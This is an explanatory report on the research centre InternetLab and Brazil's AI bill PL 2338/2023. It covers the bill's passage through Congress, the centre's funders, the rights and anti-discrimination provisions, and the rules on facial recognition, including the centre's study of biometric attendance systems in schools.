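# InternetLab and Brazil's AI bill, PL 2338/2023

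## InternetLab, the bill and how the centre took part in the debate

PL 2338/2023 is a bill to regulate artificial intelligence in Brazil. Senator Rodrigo Pacheco introduced it in May 2023, the Senate passed an amended version on 10 December 2024, and the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of Congress, has had it since March 2025. InternetLab, an independent, non-profit research centre on law and technology in São Paulo, took part in the wider debate on AI regulation in those years, but its involvement with the bill was mostly indirect. The Senate's hearing records list no speaker from InternetLab, and the centre's work on AI dealt mainly with particular uses, such as facial recognition in schools.

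### The centre and its method

InternetLab has worked since 2014 on the legal questions that new technologies raise. Its 2023 annual report divides this work into five areas: privacy and surveillance, freedom of expression, inequalities and identities, information and politics, and culture and knowledge. The centre says it produces diagnoses and recommendations based on empirical evidence. It does not operate as a consultancy or law firm, and it provides paid services only when they fit its mission of research aimed at public policy.

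A 2023 project, for example, drew on Ache a Regra ("find the rule"), InternetLab's public catalogue of the rules that companies such as YouTube, TikTok and Telegram apply to content. While sorting those rules into 24 categories, InternetLab's researchers found that the companies had none on climate disinformation. The centre then held three workshops in which researchers and activists judged twelve videos against YouTube's existing policies and discussed where the policies fell short.

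The privacy area also holds that privacy and data protection do not conflict with security, economic efficiency or public transparency, a premise that bears on any AI law. Out of concern for social justice, it looks at how inequality affects people's ability to exercise these rights. Industry used very similar language. Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2022), the transcript of a Senate hearing on 29 April 2022, records a speech by Gustavo Xavier de Camargo, legal adviser to P&D Brasil, an association of technology manufacturers. Camargo warned that heavy obligations on low-risk industrial systems could harm the economy, and ended by saying that innovation and fundamental rights do not exclude each other. Both camps could accept that these goals are compatible, but they differed over which duties should follow.

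The annual report covers AI regulation only briefly. Its introduction lists the Senate's expert commission on AI among the debates of 2023, although the commission finished its work in December 2022. The privacy chapter treats AI as background to several other discussions and notes that bills in Congress will affect its use in Brazil, but does not name PL 2338/2023. It also mentions a submission to a United Nations consultation on AI and racial discrimination, and an article by Bárbara Simão, then a research coordinator, on how pending bills rated the risk of facial recognition by private companies. The privacy area's list of publications for the year includes no paper on the bill itself.

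The centre was far more visible on other subjects. On spyware, it took part in a Supreme Court hearing and filed an *amicus curiae* brief (arguments from an outside party to assist the court) with the research organisation Data Privacy Brasil. On regulating social media platforms, it attended weekly strategy meetings with other organisations throughout 2023.

### The bill and its path through Congress

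A group of legal experts, the Commission of Jurists, drafted the text that Pacheco introduced. Pacheco, then president of the Senate, created the commission in February 2022 to write a single replacement for three older AI bills. Its eighteen members included Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge of the Superior Court of Justice, who chaired it, and the law professor Laura Schertel Mendes, the rapporteur, who was responsible for writing its report.

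In Senado Federal's *Discurso Comissão de Juristas* (2022), the speech that presented the finished draft, Villas Bôas Cueva described three pillars. The draft gives rights to affected persons, meaning people subject to an AI system's decisions or effects, whether or not they use it. It also sorts systems by risk and sets governance duties for "AI agents", meaning both suppliers and operators of a system. Senado Federal's *PL 2338/2023* (2023), the bill as introduced, likewise gives affected persons their own chapter, ahead of the risk rules.

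A system's obligations under the bill depend on its risk class. The bill prohibits uses of excessive risk and allows high-risk uses under extra duties, including algorithmic impact assessments, which examine how a system may affect people's rights, and measures to prevent discriminatory bias. The Commission treated supervision as a separate subject from the start. One of its five working groups dealt with it, and a hearing panel in May 2022 discussed what kind of regulator AI would need.

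Most of the dates below come from the Senate's procedural record, *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (Senado Federal, 2023). The date of the preliminary text comes from *Nota Técnica substituto PL 2.338/2023* (2024), a submission by the Instituto de Tecnologia e Sociedade (ITS), a research institute in Rio de Janeiro. A "substitute text" is a full replacement for a bill's wording.

| Date | Step |
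|---|---|
| 17 February 2022 | Pacheco creates the Commission of Jurists |
| 6 December 2022 | The Commission delivers its final report and draft |
| 3 May 2023 | Pacheco introduces PL 2338/2023 |
| 15 August 2023 | The Senate creates the CTIA, a temporary committee on AI; Senator Eduardo Gomes becomes its rapporteur on 23 August |
| 24 April 2024 | Gomes's office presents a preliminary substitute text |
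| 7 June to 4 July 2024 | Gomes files a report with a substitute text, then revises it on 18 June and 4 July |
| 28 November 2024 | Gomes presents a new text |
| 3 December 2024 | Gomes files further changes; the committee postpones its vote |
| 5 December 2024 | The CTIA approves the bill |
| 10 December 2024 | The full Senate approves the substitute text |
| 17 March 2025 | The Senate sends the bill to the Chamber of Deputies |

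Senators filed 198 amendments before the committee voted and another 45 on the floor. Brasil de Fato (2024), a Brazilian news outlet, reported that the committee approved the text by symbolic vote, without a roll call, after the party blocs reached an agreement. Four senators recorded their opposition on the floor: Cleitinho, Eduardo Girão, Hamilton Mourão and Magno Malta.

The Chamber has moved slowly. Its special committee on AI held twelve public hearings between 20 May and 30 September 2025, according to Data Privacy Brasil (2025). On 9 June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, postponed the vote. Lins (2026) reported in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* that deputies were still drafting their text and that Motta wanted an understanding with the Senate first. Such an understanding matters in practice because a bill that deputies amend has to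 go back to the senators. Five weeks later, Startupi reported in *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal* (2026) that the vote would wait until after the 2026 elections. The bill was still not law in mid-July 2026, and it is not established whether the Chamber has returned to it since.

### Funders with a stake in the bill

Some companies that the bill would regulate also fund InternetLab. In 2023 the centre had four institutional funders: the Ford Foundation, Luminate, the Open Society Foundations and Google Brasil. Fifteen other organisations, including Meta and TikTok, paid for specific projects. Foundations supplied 63.78% of the centre's income that year and the private sector 9.35%. The published figures do not break this down by company.

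At least two of these funders opposed the bill. Shortly before the votes of December 2024, Brasil de Fato named Google and Meta among those resisting it, alongside the industry confederation CNI. In an earlier article, the outlet had attributed the failure of a previous attempt at a committee vote to lobbying by technology companies and the CNI, and to resistance on the right. Google also argued its case in public when Ana Cecília Oliveira, its manager for government relations in Brazil, spoke at a CTIA hearing on AI governance on 3 July 2024. Staff from Google and Meta had already spoken to the Commission of Jurists in 2022.

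InternetLab's policy is to refuse money that comes with party-political work attached, or that could reasonably appear to favour private interests over the public interest. Large grants need a prior check involving its fiscal council. There is no evidence that corporate money influenced what the centre said about the bill, but it said so little in its own name that there is not much to compare with its funders' interests. The timing also matters, because the list of funders covers 2023 and the reported resistance dates from late 2024.

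### Who could speak for InternetLab

The closest link between the centre and the bill is Mariana Valente, who sat on the Commission of Jurists. InternetLab's annual report for 2023 lists Valente as associate director. DAWN's biographical page, *Mariana Valente*, gives the same post and also lists Valente as a professor of law at the University of St. Gallen in Switzerland. Valente's exact position at InternetLab in 2022 is less certain.

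Valente was one of five Commission members who coordinated its thematic groups, and co-moderated the hearing panel of 29 April 2022 on the economic and social benefits of AI. Valente welcomed the panel's participants on behalf of the Commission and mentioned no other organisation. The membership list that Senado Federal (2022) attached to the Commission's rules also gives no institution for Valente. These details suggest that Valente served in a personal capacity, though no document states this outright. Either way, the draft was the joint work of eighteen people, so its provisions should not be read as InternetLab's positions.

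InternetLab had no representative at the hearings, and the Senate's lists of speakers do not give it as any speaker's affiliation. The Commission of Jurists held twelve panels over four days in April and May 2022, followed by a two-day international seminar in June. The CTIA held fourteen hearings between 17 October 2023 and 4 September 2024.

Two people with ties to the centre spoke for other bodies, not for InternetLab. Paulo Rená da Silva Santarém, whom InternetLab's 2023 report lists on its advisory council, addressed the Commission on 28 April 2022 as a researcher at the Instituto de Referência em Internet e Sociedade (IRIS). He spoke about the foundations and principles of regulation. João Brant left InternetLab's general assembly in 2023 to become the federal government's secretary for digital policies, and in that post he spoke to the CTIA on 31 October 2023 about AI in elections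 and the spread of information.

No written submission by InternetLab to the Commission of Jurists or to Gomes's office has come to light. The Commission received 102 submissions, and in his speech Villas Bôas Cueva listed the types of contributor but named none. Gomes's office took comments on the preliminary substitute text from 24 April to 8 May 2024. On 17 May, ITS complained in its *Requerimento por transparência na consulta pública do Projeto de Lei 2.338/2023* (2024) that the Senate had received more than 2,000 pages and published none of them.

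InternetLab's weekly bulletin, the *Semanário*, had 41 issues in 2023 and more than 5,500 subscribers, but it is a digest of internet policy news, so an item there about the bill would not amount to a position of the centre. The same is largely true of articles in InternetLab's academic journal. *Participação cidadã e regulação da inteligência artificial* (Garcia and Venturini, 2024), published there, analyses which sectors the Commission of Jurists had heard. Both authors work for Derechos Digitales, a Latin American digital-rights organisation, and Venturini had spoken at one of the hearings under study.

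The Coalizão Direitos na Rede, a Brazilian coalition of digital-rights organisations, took joint positions on the bill. According to InternetLab's annual report, the centre belonged to the coalition in 2023 and sat on its working group on platform regulation. The report's account of that year's coalition work does not mention the separate group on AI.

The coalition addressed the Senate at several points. On 30 June 2022 Picolo (2022), a director of the research organisation Lapin, sent the Commission of Jurists a contribution from "undersigned" members of the coalition, which then had 51 member organisations. In August 2023 the coalition issued a technical note on the bill, *Nota Técnica • Projeto de Lei N° 2338/2023* (Coalizão Direitos na Rede, 2023), which warned, among other things, that AI systems could entrench structural discrimination. Paula Guedes, a researcher in the coalition's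 AI group, spoke for it before the CTIA on 2 July 2024. It is unconfirmed whether InternetLab signed the 2022 contribution or the 2023 note. As a member of the coalition, the centre probably sympathised broadly with its arguments, but membership does not show that it endorsed each demand.

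## The rights chapter and protection against discrimination

The 2023 bill gives six rights to anyone affected by an AI system, whatever the system's risk class. The Senate later limited three of these rights to high-risk systems and narrowed the definition of discrimination. InternetLab's main contribution on this subject was a study of how an automated benefit programme had excluded people. Another organisation presented the study to the Commission of Jurists.

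### The six rights in the 2023 bill

Article 5 lists the rights, and later articles set out the corresponding duties. The bill mostly does not specify whether the supplier or the operator must answer a particular request, but both must tell people how to exercise their rights.

The right to prior information applies before a person contracts for or uses a system. The person must be told that the interaction or decision is automated, what the system does, what its consequences are, who operates it, what role humans play and which categories of personal data it uses. The person must also be told about measures on security, reliability and non-discrimination.

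Explanations are given only on request, and any affected person can request one for a decision, recommendation or prediction, however minor. The answer must be free, understandable and provided within fifteen days, a deadline that can be extended once by another fifteen. It covers the system's logic, how much the system contributed to the decision, the data and their source, and the criteria applied to that person's case.

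A person can contest a decision only if it has relevant legal effects or a significant impact on their interests. They can then ask for a review, have incomplete, inaccurate or outdated data corrected, and challenge discriminatory or unreasonable inferences, including those based on statistically unreliable methods.

The same threshold applies to requests for human intervention or review. An operator can forgo human review only if it is demonstrably impossible, and must then find another effective way to re-examine the decision and repair any damage. A human must make the final decision, even if nobody asks, when the outcome would be hard to reverse or could endanger someone's life or physical safety.

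The protection against discrimination does not depend on a request or an individual decision. Article 12 bans implementing or using systems that may lead to direct, indirect, illegal or abusive discrimination. All suppliers and operators must manage their data to prevent bias. Those responsible for high-risk systems must also keep automatic logs, check whether their data cover the affected groups properly, and form an inclusive design team.

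The right to privacy adds the least, since it mainly refers to existing laws such as Brazil's General Data Protection Law of 2018. People can enforce any of the six rights before administrative bodies or in court, individually or collectively.

### Direct and indirect discrimination

The bill defines discrimination as any distinction, exclusion, restriction or preference whose purpose or effect is to deny or limit the equal enjoyment of rights because of personal characteristics such as race, gender, disability, age, socioeconomic class or political opinion. It does not define direct discrimination separately, but the general definition would clearly cover a system that gave applicants lower scores because they were Black.

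Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule, practice or criterion can disadvantage members of a specific group. The bill makes an exception if the rule, practice or criterion has a reasonable and legitimate objective or justification in light of the right to equality.

Silvio Almeida, a jurist from the Instituto Luiz Gama, had explained indirect discrimination to the Commission of Jurists at its hearing on bias on 12 May 2022. In the transcript published by Senado Federal, Almeida describes a case from the 1970s in which a US electricity company used intelligence tests to decide promotions. Because American schools had been segregated, the tests measured what white pupils had been taught rather than ability. The US Supreme Court found indirect discrimination, and Almeida urged the Commission to consider the concept when regulating AI.

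### What the Senate changed

Coalizão Direitos na Rede's *Pílulas de Conhecimento sobre IA* (2025) reprints articles 5 to 11 as they stood before the Chamber of Deputies. The wording matches Zanatta and Rielli's account, in *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil* (2024), of the version the CTIA approved on 5 December 2024, five days before the floor vote.

| Right | 2023 bill | Text before the Chamber |
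|---|---|---|
| Information | All systems; detailed, and given in advance | All systems; covers interactions with AI and their automated nature, except for systems used only for cybersecurity or cyberdefence |
| Explanation | All systems; within fifteen days | High-risk systems only; within a "reasonable" time and subject to trade secrets |
| Contesting a decision | All systems, if the effect is serious enough | High-risk systems only |
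| Human review | All systems, if the effect is serious enough | High-risk systems only, depending on context, risk and the state of technology |
| Non-discrimination | All systems | All systems, but only against "unlawful or abusive" discrimination |
| Privacy | All systems | All systems |

The rewritten bill extends the rights of affected individuals to groups. It also no longer requires people to show a serious effect before they contest a high-risk system's decision.

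But much more now depends on how a system is classified. The 2023 bill required every supplier to assess a system's risk before putting it on the market. Zanatta and Rielli write that companies "may" do so under the committee's version. The 2023 bill also listed credit rating as a high-risk use, but it does not appear in their list for the committee's version. A borrower rejected by an automated system might therefore have to argue that credit is an essential private service or rely on the three rights that cover all systems.

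The later text also weakened human supervision of high-risk systems. It waives supervision if it is demonstrably impossible or would take disproportionate effort, provided that the company adopts effective alternatives. The 2023 bill had no such waiver. Coalizão Direitos na Rede objected in 2025 that a system humans cannot supervise should not be on the market. It accepted that rights should vary with risk, but wanted the high-risk rights to apply to any system shown to be dangerous or harmful.

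The new definition of indirect discrimination may matter most in court. Under the 2023 text, a neutral criterion that disadvantaged a group counted as discriminatory unless it had a good justification. In the committee's version, it counts only if the criterion is itself abusive or unlawful. Neither definition sets the burden of proof, but victims would probably have a harder case to make under the later one. The 2023 ban on systems that may discriminate also has no counterpart in articles 5 to 11 of the committee's version.

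### A refused benefit claim under both texts

Suppose a city uses an AI system to decide food benefit claims, and the system refuses any claim whose address is missing from the postal database. The rule would exclude almost everyone in an Indigenous village without street names, even though it does not mention ethnicity.

The 2023 bill classifies this system as high-risk because it assesses eligibility for public assistance. The city would have had to hold a public consultation and hearing beforehand and use representative data tested for bias, so someone might have noticed the problem early. A refused claimant could ask for an explanation and learn within fifteen days, or thirty at most, that the address rule had decided the case. The claimant could then contest the refusal and have a public official review it.

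The villagers could also sue together for indirect discrimination. The city would probably reply that address checks prevent fraud. Preventing fraud is a legitimate aim, so the outcome would depend on whether the rule was reasonable when a local health post, for example, could confirm where people lived. If the villagers won, the city would have to compensate them for the damage it had caused, even without proof of fault.

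Under the later text, the system is still high risk, so the claimant keeps the rights to an explanation, a challenge and human review. But the authority that enforces the law would set the deadlines, replacing the fifteen-day limit. A private supplier might also invoke trade secrecy to withhold part of the system's logic. In court, the villagers would have to persuade the judge that the address rule was abusive or unlawful, and its uneven effect might not be enough to show this. A judge could well agree with them, but under the 2023 wording, the city would have had to justify the rule once that effect was shown.

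### InternetLab's study of emergency aid

InternetLab has no known statement on the rights chapter or the definitions of discrimination, but its research came up at the May 2022 hearing on bias. Jamila Venturini, co-executive director of Derechos Digitales, told the Commission about a study of Brazil's emergency aid, the cash payments the government made during the pandemic in 2020 and 2021.

InternetLab had produced the study, *O Auxílio Emergencial no Brasil* (2022), with Derechos Digitales. Its authors were Clarice Tavares, Juliana Fonteles, Bárbara Simão and Mariana Valente, who was by then a member of the Commission. Derechos Digitales (2022) listed it as one of six case studies in its written submission to the Commission. The case studies were part of a project that examined automated systems already in use in Latin American public services and drew recommendations from them based on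 human-rights criteria. The other Brazilian case was the national employment service.

According to Venturini's summary in the Senado Federal transcript, an algorithm decided who received the emergency aid, without human review. People who were refused had no administrative appeal, so they turned to the courts and overloaded them. The study identified at least four forms of exclusion: missing documents, lack of digital access, limited access to justice, and outdated databases or registration errors. Venturini also acknowledged that the programme had got money to a large part of the population.

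These findings support several of the rights that later appeared in the bill. A right to correct data would help someone wrongly excluded by an old database, and human review would let people seek a remedy without going to court. The bill does much less for people who lack documents or internet access, because they may never receive a decision they could contest. A way to apply in person would probably help them more than an explanation.

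It is also unclear whether the emergency-aid algorithm would count as AI under the 2023 bill, which covers systems that infer how to reach a goal through machine learning or through logic and knowledge representation. A program that only checks applicants against a database might fall outside that definition. Venturini had raised a similar concern about the older bills, warning that some automated public systems make decisions more opaque and put rights at risk even though they use no machine learning.

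The study is limited as evidence because it covers a single programme and Venturini gave the Commission no figures for how many people each form of exclusion had affected. The study fits InternetLab's wider interest in inequality, but it came out months before the Commission finished its draft, so it is not a comment on the bill.

### The coalition's proposals of August 2023

The Coalizão Direitos na Rede commented in detail on the rights chapter in a technical note by Azevedo, Buarque and Pereira (2023), of Lapin.

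Article 7 gave people a right to information before "contracting or using" a system, but many of those affected do neither. When a bank uses software to assess a customer's credit profile, for example, the customer doesn't use the software. The coalition's most practical proposal was to apply the right whenever someone interacted with a system or a system processed their personal data. The coalition also wanted people to receive short, plain warnings about possible harms, and cautioned against giving them so much information that they could not understand any of it.

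The coalition's note also proposed adding an explicit right to human "review" to article 5, defining affected groups as well as affected individuals, and distinguishing developers from those who supply or apply a system. All three ideas appear in some form in the later Senate text, although it limits human review to high-risk systems. It is not documented whether the note led to these changes. The note proposed no changes to either definition of discrimination.

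Azevedo and colleagues also called for audits, arguing that public authorities should be able to inspect systems regardless of trade secrets and that accredited researchers and civil society groups should be able to investigate on behalf of the public. To show that outsiders can detect bias without fully understanding how a system works, they cited InternetLab's *Algo_Ritmos* project, which used bots to look for gender bias in the artists that music platforms recommended.

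### Objections to the duties and to the Commission

Zanatta and Rielli recall that in 2021 and 2022 a large part of the private sector argued for a law of general principles without risk rules. Later criticism focused more on how duties were divided. Senator Carlos Portinho proposed an amendment to balance companies' obligations against their position in the value chain, according to a 2024 report by the rapporteur, published by the Senado Federal. IAB, a lawyers' institute, also warned that excessive regulation could block innovation.

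The complaint that the rights were too broad has some force against the right to an explanation in the 2023 text, which had no threshold. A viewer could have demanded that a streaming service explain why it recommended a particular film. The complaint is less convincing against the rights to contest a decision and to obtain human review, which already applied only to decisions with a serious effect. The Senate went further than this problem required by limiting all three rights to high-risk systems.

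In reply, Venturini, a supporter of detailed rules, told the Commission that declarations of principle alone could not offer enough protection. Zanatta and Rielli of Data Privacy Brasil, who also supported detailed rules, argued that a law without specific rules for excessive and high risks would be ineffective, and that risk regulation could be lighter for small businesses. The 2023 bill allowed the authority to set different conditions for small companies and startups.

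Industry won some late concessions in the text of 28 November 2024, which eased the duties on high-risk systems and, at the CNI's request, dropped several protections for workers. Data Privacy Brasil's *Nota pública sobre votação do projeto de lei de Inteligência Artificial* (2024) supported that text despite the losses for workers, but called the lobbying by powerful industries extremely worrying. Two days later Gomes named the banking federation Febraban and the São Paulo industry federation FIESP among the bill's supporters, alongside the Coalizão Direitos na Rede. It is not clear who asked for the narrower rights chapter.

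IRIS's *Inteligência Artificial e Discriminação Racial no Brasil* (2024) criticized the Commission that wrote the draft for having no Afro-descendant Brazilians among its eighteen members, although Afro-descendants are the largest part of the population. According to the coalition's 2023 note, 47% of Brazilians described themselves as *pardo* (mixed-race or brown) and 9.1% as *preto* (Black) in 2021.

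Tarcízio Silva, a researcher on algorithmic racism and a member of the coalition, had already raised the problem at the hearing on bias. Silva cited a survey of 113 Black technology specialists in Brazil, who ranked the disregard of Black people's intellectual and professional contributions as the most important issue. Silva said the Commission's make-up was an example of that exclusion.

No reply from the Commission is known. IRIS acknowledged that organisations working against discrimination had submitted proposals to the Commission at the hearings and in writing. One of these, IRIS's *Marco Legal da Inteligência Artificial* (2022), asked for principles specifically on anti-racism. The 2023 bill only partly met this request. It names race, colour and ethnicity in its definition of discrimination and its ban on discriminatory systems, but its list of principles refers to non-discrimination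 in general and does not mention racism.

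## Facial recognition and biometric surveillance

The 2023 bill would have let police run continuous facial recognition in public places only under a specific federal law and with a court order. The Senate replaced this with a general ban with four exceptions. Critics say the exceptions cover most of what police already do. InternetLab has no known statement on either version, but in March 2022 it signed an open letter asking for a total ban on facial recognition in public security. A year later it published a study concluding that the technology was inadequate for public schools.

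### The biometric rules in 2023 and 2024

Remote biometric identification uses bodily features to identify people at a distance, usually by comparing faces on camera with a database. Article 15 of the bill that Senado Federal published in 2023 covers continuous use of this technology for public security. The article is among the rules on excessive risk, but it allows the technology under certain conditions. In 2025, Coalizão Direitos na Rede reprinted the Senate's later wording, which is now part of article 13.

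| | 2023 bill | Text passed in December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Continuous identification in publicly accessible places, for public security | Real-time identification in publicly accessible places, whatever the purpose |
| General rule | Use only under the conditions below | A ban on development and use, with four exceptions |
| Specific federal law | Necessary in every case | Not necessary |
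| Criminal investigations | Court order; maximum sentence above two years | Prior court order; reasonable evidence against the suspect; no other means of proof; not a minor offence |
| Victims and missing people | Court order | No prior court order; also covers serious and imminent threats to life or physical safety |
| Crimes in progress | Court order | Crimes punishable by more than two years in prison; police must inform a judge immediately |
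| Fugitives and warrants | No separate exception | Recapture of fugitive defendants; arrest warrants and restrictive measures ordered by a court |
| Human check | An official reviews the match before anyone acts on it | An official reviews the match, with no rule on when |

All four exceptions in the later text are subject to strict necessity, proportionality and judicial control. Only the one for investigations explicitly requires a judge's approval in advance.

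Under the 2023 bill, a city's police could not use facial recognition on their camera network to find a man suspected of armed robbery until Congress had passed a separate law allowing such searches. They would then need a judge to authorise the search as part of that robbery case, and an officer would have to check any match before approaching him.

Under the Senate's text, the police could go to a judge straight away, but they would have to show reasonable evidence against a suspect and explain why they could not prove the case by other means. If a court had already issued an arrest warrant, they could use the cameras without a further order, and the offence would not have to be serious. They could try to load every outstanding warrant into the system and leave it running. A court might find this disproportionate, but the article sets no limit on how long a search can last or how many people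 it can target. In both versions, the cameras would scan everyone who walked past.

Neither article clearly covers searches of recorded footage. The 2023 bill separately classed all biometric identification systems as high-risk, so such searches would at least have carried extra duties. The coalition complained that the Senate had not specified which risk class or governance rules applied to the uses it exempted from the ban. Brasil de Fato's *Senado aprova PL da inteligência artificial* (2024) gave mass surveillance in public spaces as an example of high risk, but also listed real-time facial recognition in those spaces among the restricted uses.

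### InternetLab's study of public schools

InternetLab's most detailed work on facial recognition is about schools. In *Surveillance technologies and education*, Tavares, Simão and colleagues (2023) began with search engines and national news sites. They then checked local news, government websites and transparency portals, sent freedom-of-information requests to the authorities, and interviewed public managers and four specialists.

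They found fifteen projects across all five regions of Brazil. The state of Tocantins ran one and municipalities ran the rest, including Fortaleza, Goiânia, Rio de Janeiro and Porto Alegre. Six of the projects were in the Southeast. Only three were fully in place. Betim had the technology in 69 schools and Jaboatão dos Guararapes in 125, while Goiânia reported 336 schools with the necessary infrastructure. Three more were at an early stage, five had ended, and four authorities gave too little information to determine their projects' status.

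The authors called this a first analysis, not a complete count, and a search that starts from the news will miss unpublicised projects. A later survey gives a better idea of scale. According to Cetic.br's *Escolas, por uso de sistema de identificação dos alunos por reconhecimento facial*, 6% of primary and secondary schools identified pupils this way, as did 9% of state-run schools and 14% of schools in the South. Schmidt and Coelho (2026), in *Blocked in Europe, deployed abroad*, reported on the use of European-made facial recognition software in schools in Paraná, a southern state.

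All fifteen projects were meant to record attendance automatically, generally by capturing pupils' facial biometrics and storing them in a database. In Morrinhos, the company that managed the system also had access to pupils' full names, addresses, email addresses and taxpayer numbers. Five municipalities kept the data after pupils left school, but Tocantins and Itanhaém said they deleted it. Morrinhos passed attendance records to the child protection agency when a pupil was often absent. Two municipalities also wanted to use attendance data to manage Bolsa Família, a cash benefit that depends partly on children going to school.

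Tavares and colleagues warned that nobody can replace stolen biometric data, and that criminal investigators might eventually gain access to school databases. Thieves had already taken a facial recognition device from a school in Governador Valadares.

No authority reported assessing the risk of bias or the wider effect on human rights before it started using facial recognition. Officials in Jaboatão dos Guararapes claimed 100% accuracy and said there was "no possibility of violation of human rights". Xaxim admitted that its system had marked a pupil who was at school as absent. The researchers cited earlier findings that facial recognition is less accurate for Black women than for white men, and noted that children's faces change quickly. They did not test any of the systems, so their evidence covers missing safeguards but not error rates.

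The authors accepted that the authorities had legitimate aims, such as saving teachers' time and keeping children in school. But they argued that facial recognition would not fix overcrowded classrooms, hunger or child labour, and saw no benefits that justified the risks. They called its use in public schools "inadequate". They recommended carrying out impact assessments before schools adopt any surveillance technology, giving teachers and pupils a say, and disclosing contracts more fully.

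### What the study implies for the bill

The study came out two months before Pacheco introduced the bill, so the following comparison is inference, not InternetLab's own view. The 2023 list of high-risk uses includes student monitoring and biometric identification. A facial attendance system would therefore have needed an algorithmic impact assessment and measures against bias, which were missing from all the projects in the study. Developers would also have had to design systems aimed at children so that children could understand how they worked.

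These duties would have addressed much of InternetLab's criticism of how authorities ran the projects. But high-risk systems would still be legal, so the duties would not have resolved its more basic objection that facial recognition is the wrong tool for schools.

The rules on public places probably would not have stopped these projects either. The 2023 article applies only to public security, which does not include recording school attendance. The later ban is not limited to public security and might cover a camera that scans everyone at a school gate. But in the system BiomTech supplied to Betim and Morrinhos, pupils walk up to a device, and it is doubtful whether this counts as identification at a distance.

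### A ban, a moratorium or strict conditions

InternetLab asked for a ban on digital recognition technologies in policing. It signed Coalizão Direitos na Rede's *Carta aberta pelo banimento total do uso das tecnologias digitais de reconhecimento* (8 March 2022) in its own name, although it is a member of the coalition, which is listed separately. The letter is part of the campaign Tire Meu Rosto da Sua Mira ("take my face out of your sights") and expressly asks for a ban, not just a moratorium.

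The signatories also rejected strict conditions as an alternative, because in their view no technical or legal safeguard could remove the threat. They argued that better accuracy would not help, since more accurate systems would make it easier to track groups that already face discrimination. They wanted governments to stop existing projects, offer redress to people whose rights they had violated, and publish figures on spending, arrests and false matches.

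The coalition emailed this demand, in a letter with InternetLab's name on it, to the Commission of Jurists on 20 June 2022, almost six months before the Commission delivered its draft. The 2023 bill did not adopt the ban, but it would have delayed police use by requiring a separate law first.

The letter covers only public security, so it does not establish what InternetLab wanted for schools. The school study recommends against facial recognition but does not propose a legal ban or a moratorium. It also recommends impact assessments, which implies that schools may still consider some surveillance technologies.

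The campaign repeated its demand after Gomes presented his preliminary text in April 2024. That draft had dropped the need for a federal law and added the exception for fugitives and warrants. In a submission to Gomes dated 9 May, Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2024) and its partners proposed deleting every exception. The six listed authors are the campaign, the coalition, the criminal-justice network Rede de Justiça Criminal, the criminal-law institute IBCCrim, the group Complexos, and a research group at the national school of the Federal Public Defender's Office. InternetLab is not among them. Its 2022 signature shows that it supported the same basic demand, but not that it endorsed this submission.

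The submission also proposed extending the ban on systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities to systems that restrict children's freedom or the development of their personality. It cited the monitoring of pupils' emotions in schools in Paraná. The proposal goes further than InternetLab's 2023 recommendations.

### The case for exceptions

Facial recognition was already widespread in Brazilian policing when the Senate wrote its exceptions. Rodrigues (2025) reported in *Estudo aponta riscos de tecnologias de reconhecimento facial* that the Federal Public Defender's Office and CESeC, a public security research centre, had traced the technology's spread to the years after the 2014 World Cup.

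At a hearing in Rio de Janeiro's state assembly, reported by Brasil de Fato, a police major put facial recognition's rate of false positives at 9% to 10% and said that procedures reduced the harm. The state's military police also suggested prohibiting arrests based on a facial match alone. A practical argument against the 2023 bill is that it required a court order even for a crime in progress, when officers may have no time to get one. The Senate's rule of informing a judge immediately afterwards is more workable.

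But if the major's figure refers to alerts, about one in ten would point to the wrong person. Procedures do not always catch such mistakes in time. Transparência Brasil's *Position on PL 2338/2020 and biometric identification systems (facial recognition)* (2025) describes how police held an 80-year-old man for ten hours after São Paulo's camera system confused him with a wanted rapist. A rule against arrests based only on a match might have prevented his detention, but probably not the first encounter with the police.

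Opponents also object to the cost. Transparência Brasil put Bahia's spending on facial recognition since 2019 at 600 million reais and questioned whether the results justified it. But their main objection is that the cameras have to scan everyone to find one person, which would be true even if the technology were cheap and accurate. Supporters of exceptions accept that intrusion if it helps police find a suspect or a missing child. The campaign considers the scanning itself a violation, so better procedures cannot settle the disagreement.

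The lawyer Patricia Peck made the case for private security at a Senate hearing on the bill. In *Categorização e avaliação de riscos em sistemas de IA*, she argued that the high-risk rules on student monitoring and emotion recognition could significantly raise costs for nurseries, schools and care homes, which she said should benefit from the technology. She recommended either less detailed rules or explicit provision for video surveillance with remote biometrics, for purposes such as preventing incidents and protecting children, older people and people with disabilities.

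The school study offers a partial reply. Eight of the municipalities gave security as a reason for their projects, but the study expresses doubt that facial recognition could deal effectively with problems such as violence. Cost is also a weak reason to drop impact assessments, since none of the authorities in the study had reported one on human rights. There is no known reply about care homes in particular.

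Peck makes a stronger point about the ban's scope, which covers all publicly accessible places, while the exceptions deal only with policing and the courts. This leaves shops, banks and football stadiums unsure of their position. The coalition's 2025 proposal would remove much of this doubt by limiting the ban to public security, with no exceptions. It would also leave private systems outside the ban, even if they shared data with the police. In 2023, InternetLab studied a similar overlap between private surveillance and policing in street cameras installed by residents' associations and private condominiums. It was concerned about the privacy of passers-by and reported arrangements to share footage with security agencies, but it did not link this work to the bill.

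### The Chamber's proposal to loosen the rules

In late 2025 Aguinaldo Ribeiro, the bill's rapporteur in the Chamber of Deputies, proposed relaxing the Senate's rules. According to Transparência Brasil, Ribeiro called them "too restrictive" and said that limits on facial recognition would affect essential sectors such as public security.

The campaign and the coalition responded in the statement that Transparência Brasil published on 18 December 2025. They said the exceptions already covered every current use in policing and criminal prosecution, and the bill set no governance rules for those uses. They asked Ribeiro to reconsider and add controls and limits. They called the technology's use for mass surveillance unconstitutional, but their request was milder than the ban without exceptions that the coalition had sought earlier that year.

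If the exceptions are as broad as the campaign says, looser rules would not make many more police uses legal. They could still affect individual cases, for example by removing the requirement that police get a court order before using the technology in an investigation, or the requirement that they have no other means of proof.

No revised wording from the Chamber is known. Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei nº 1828/2023* (2026) records that a separate bill, on facial recognition and other automated biometric identification by public bodies and operators of essential public services, reached the Senate from the Chamber on 1 September 2026. It could become the specific federal law that the 2023 version of PL 2338 required before police could use these systems, though the Senate's version of PL 2338 would not make police wait for such a law.

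## The removal of the information-integrity provisions

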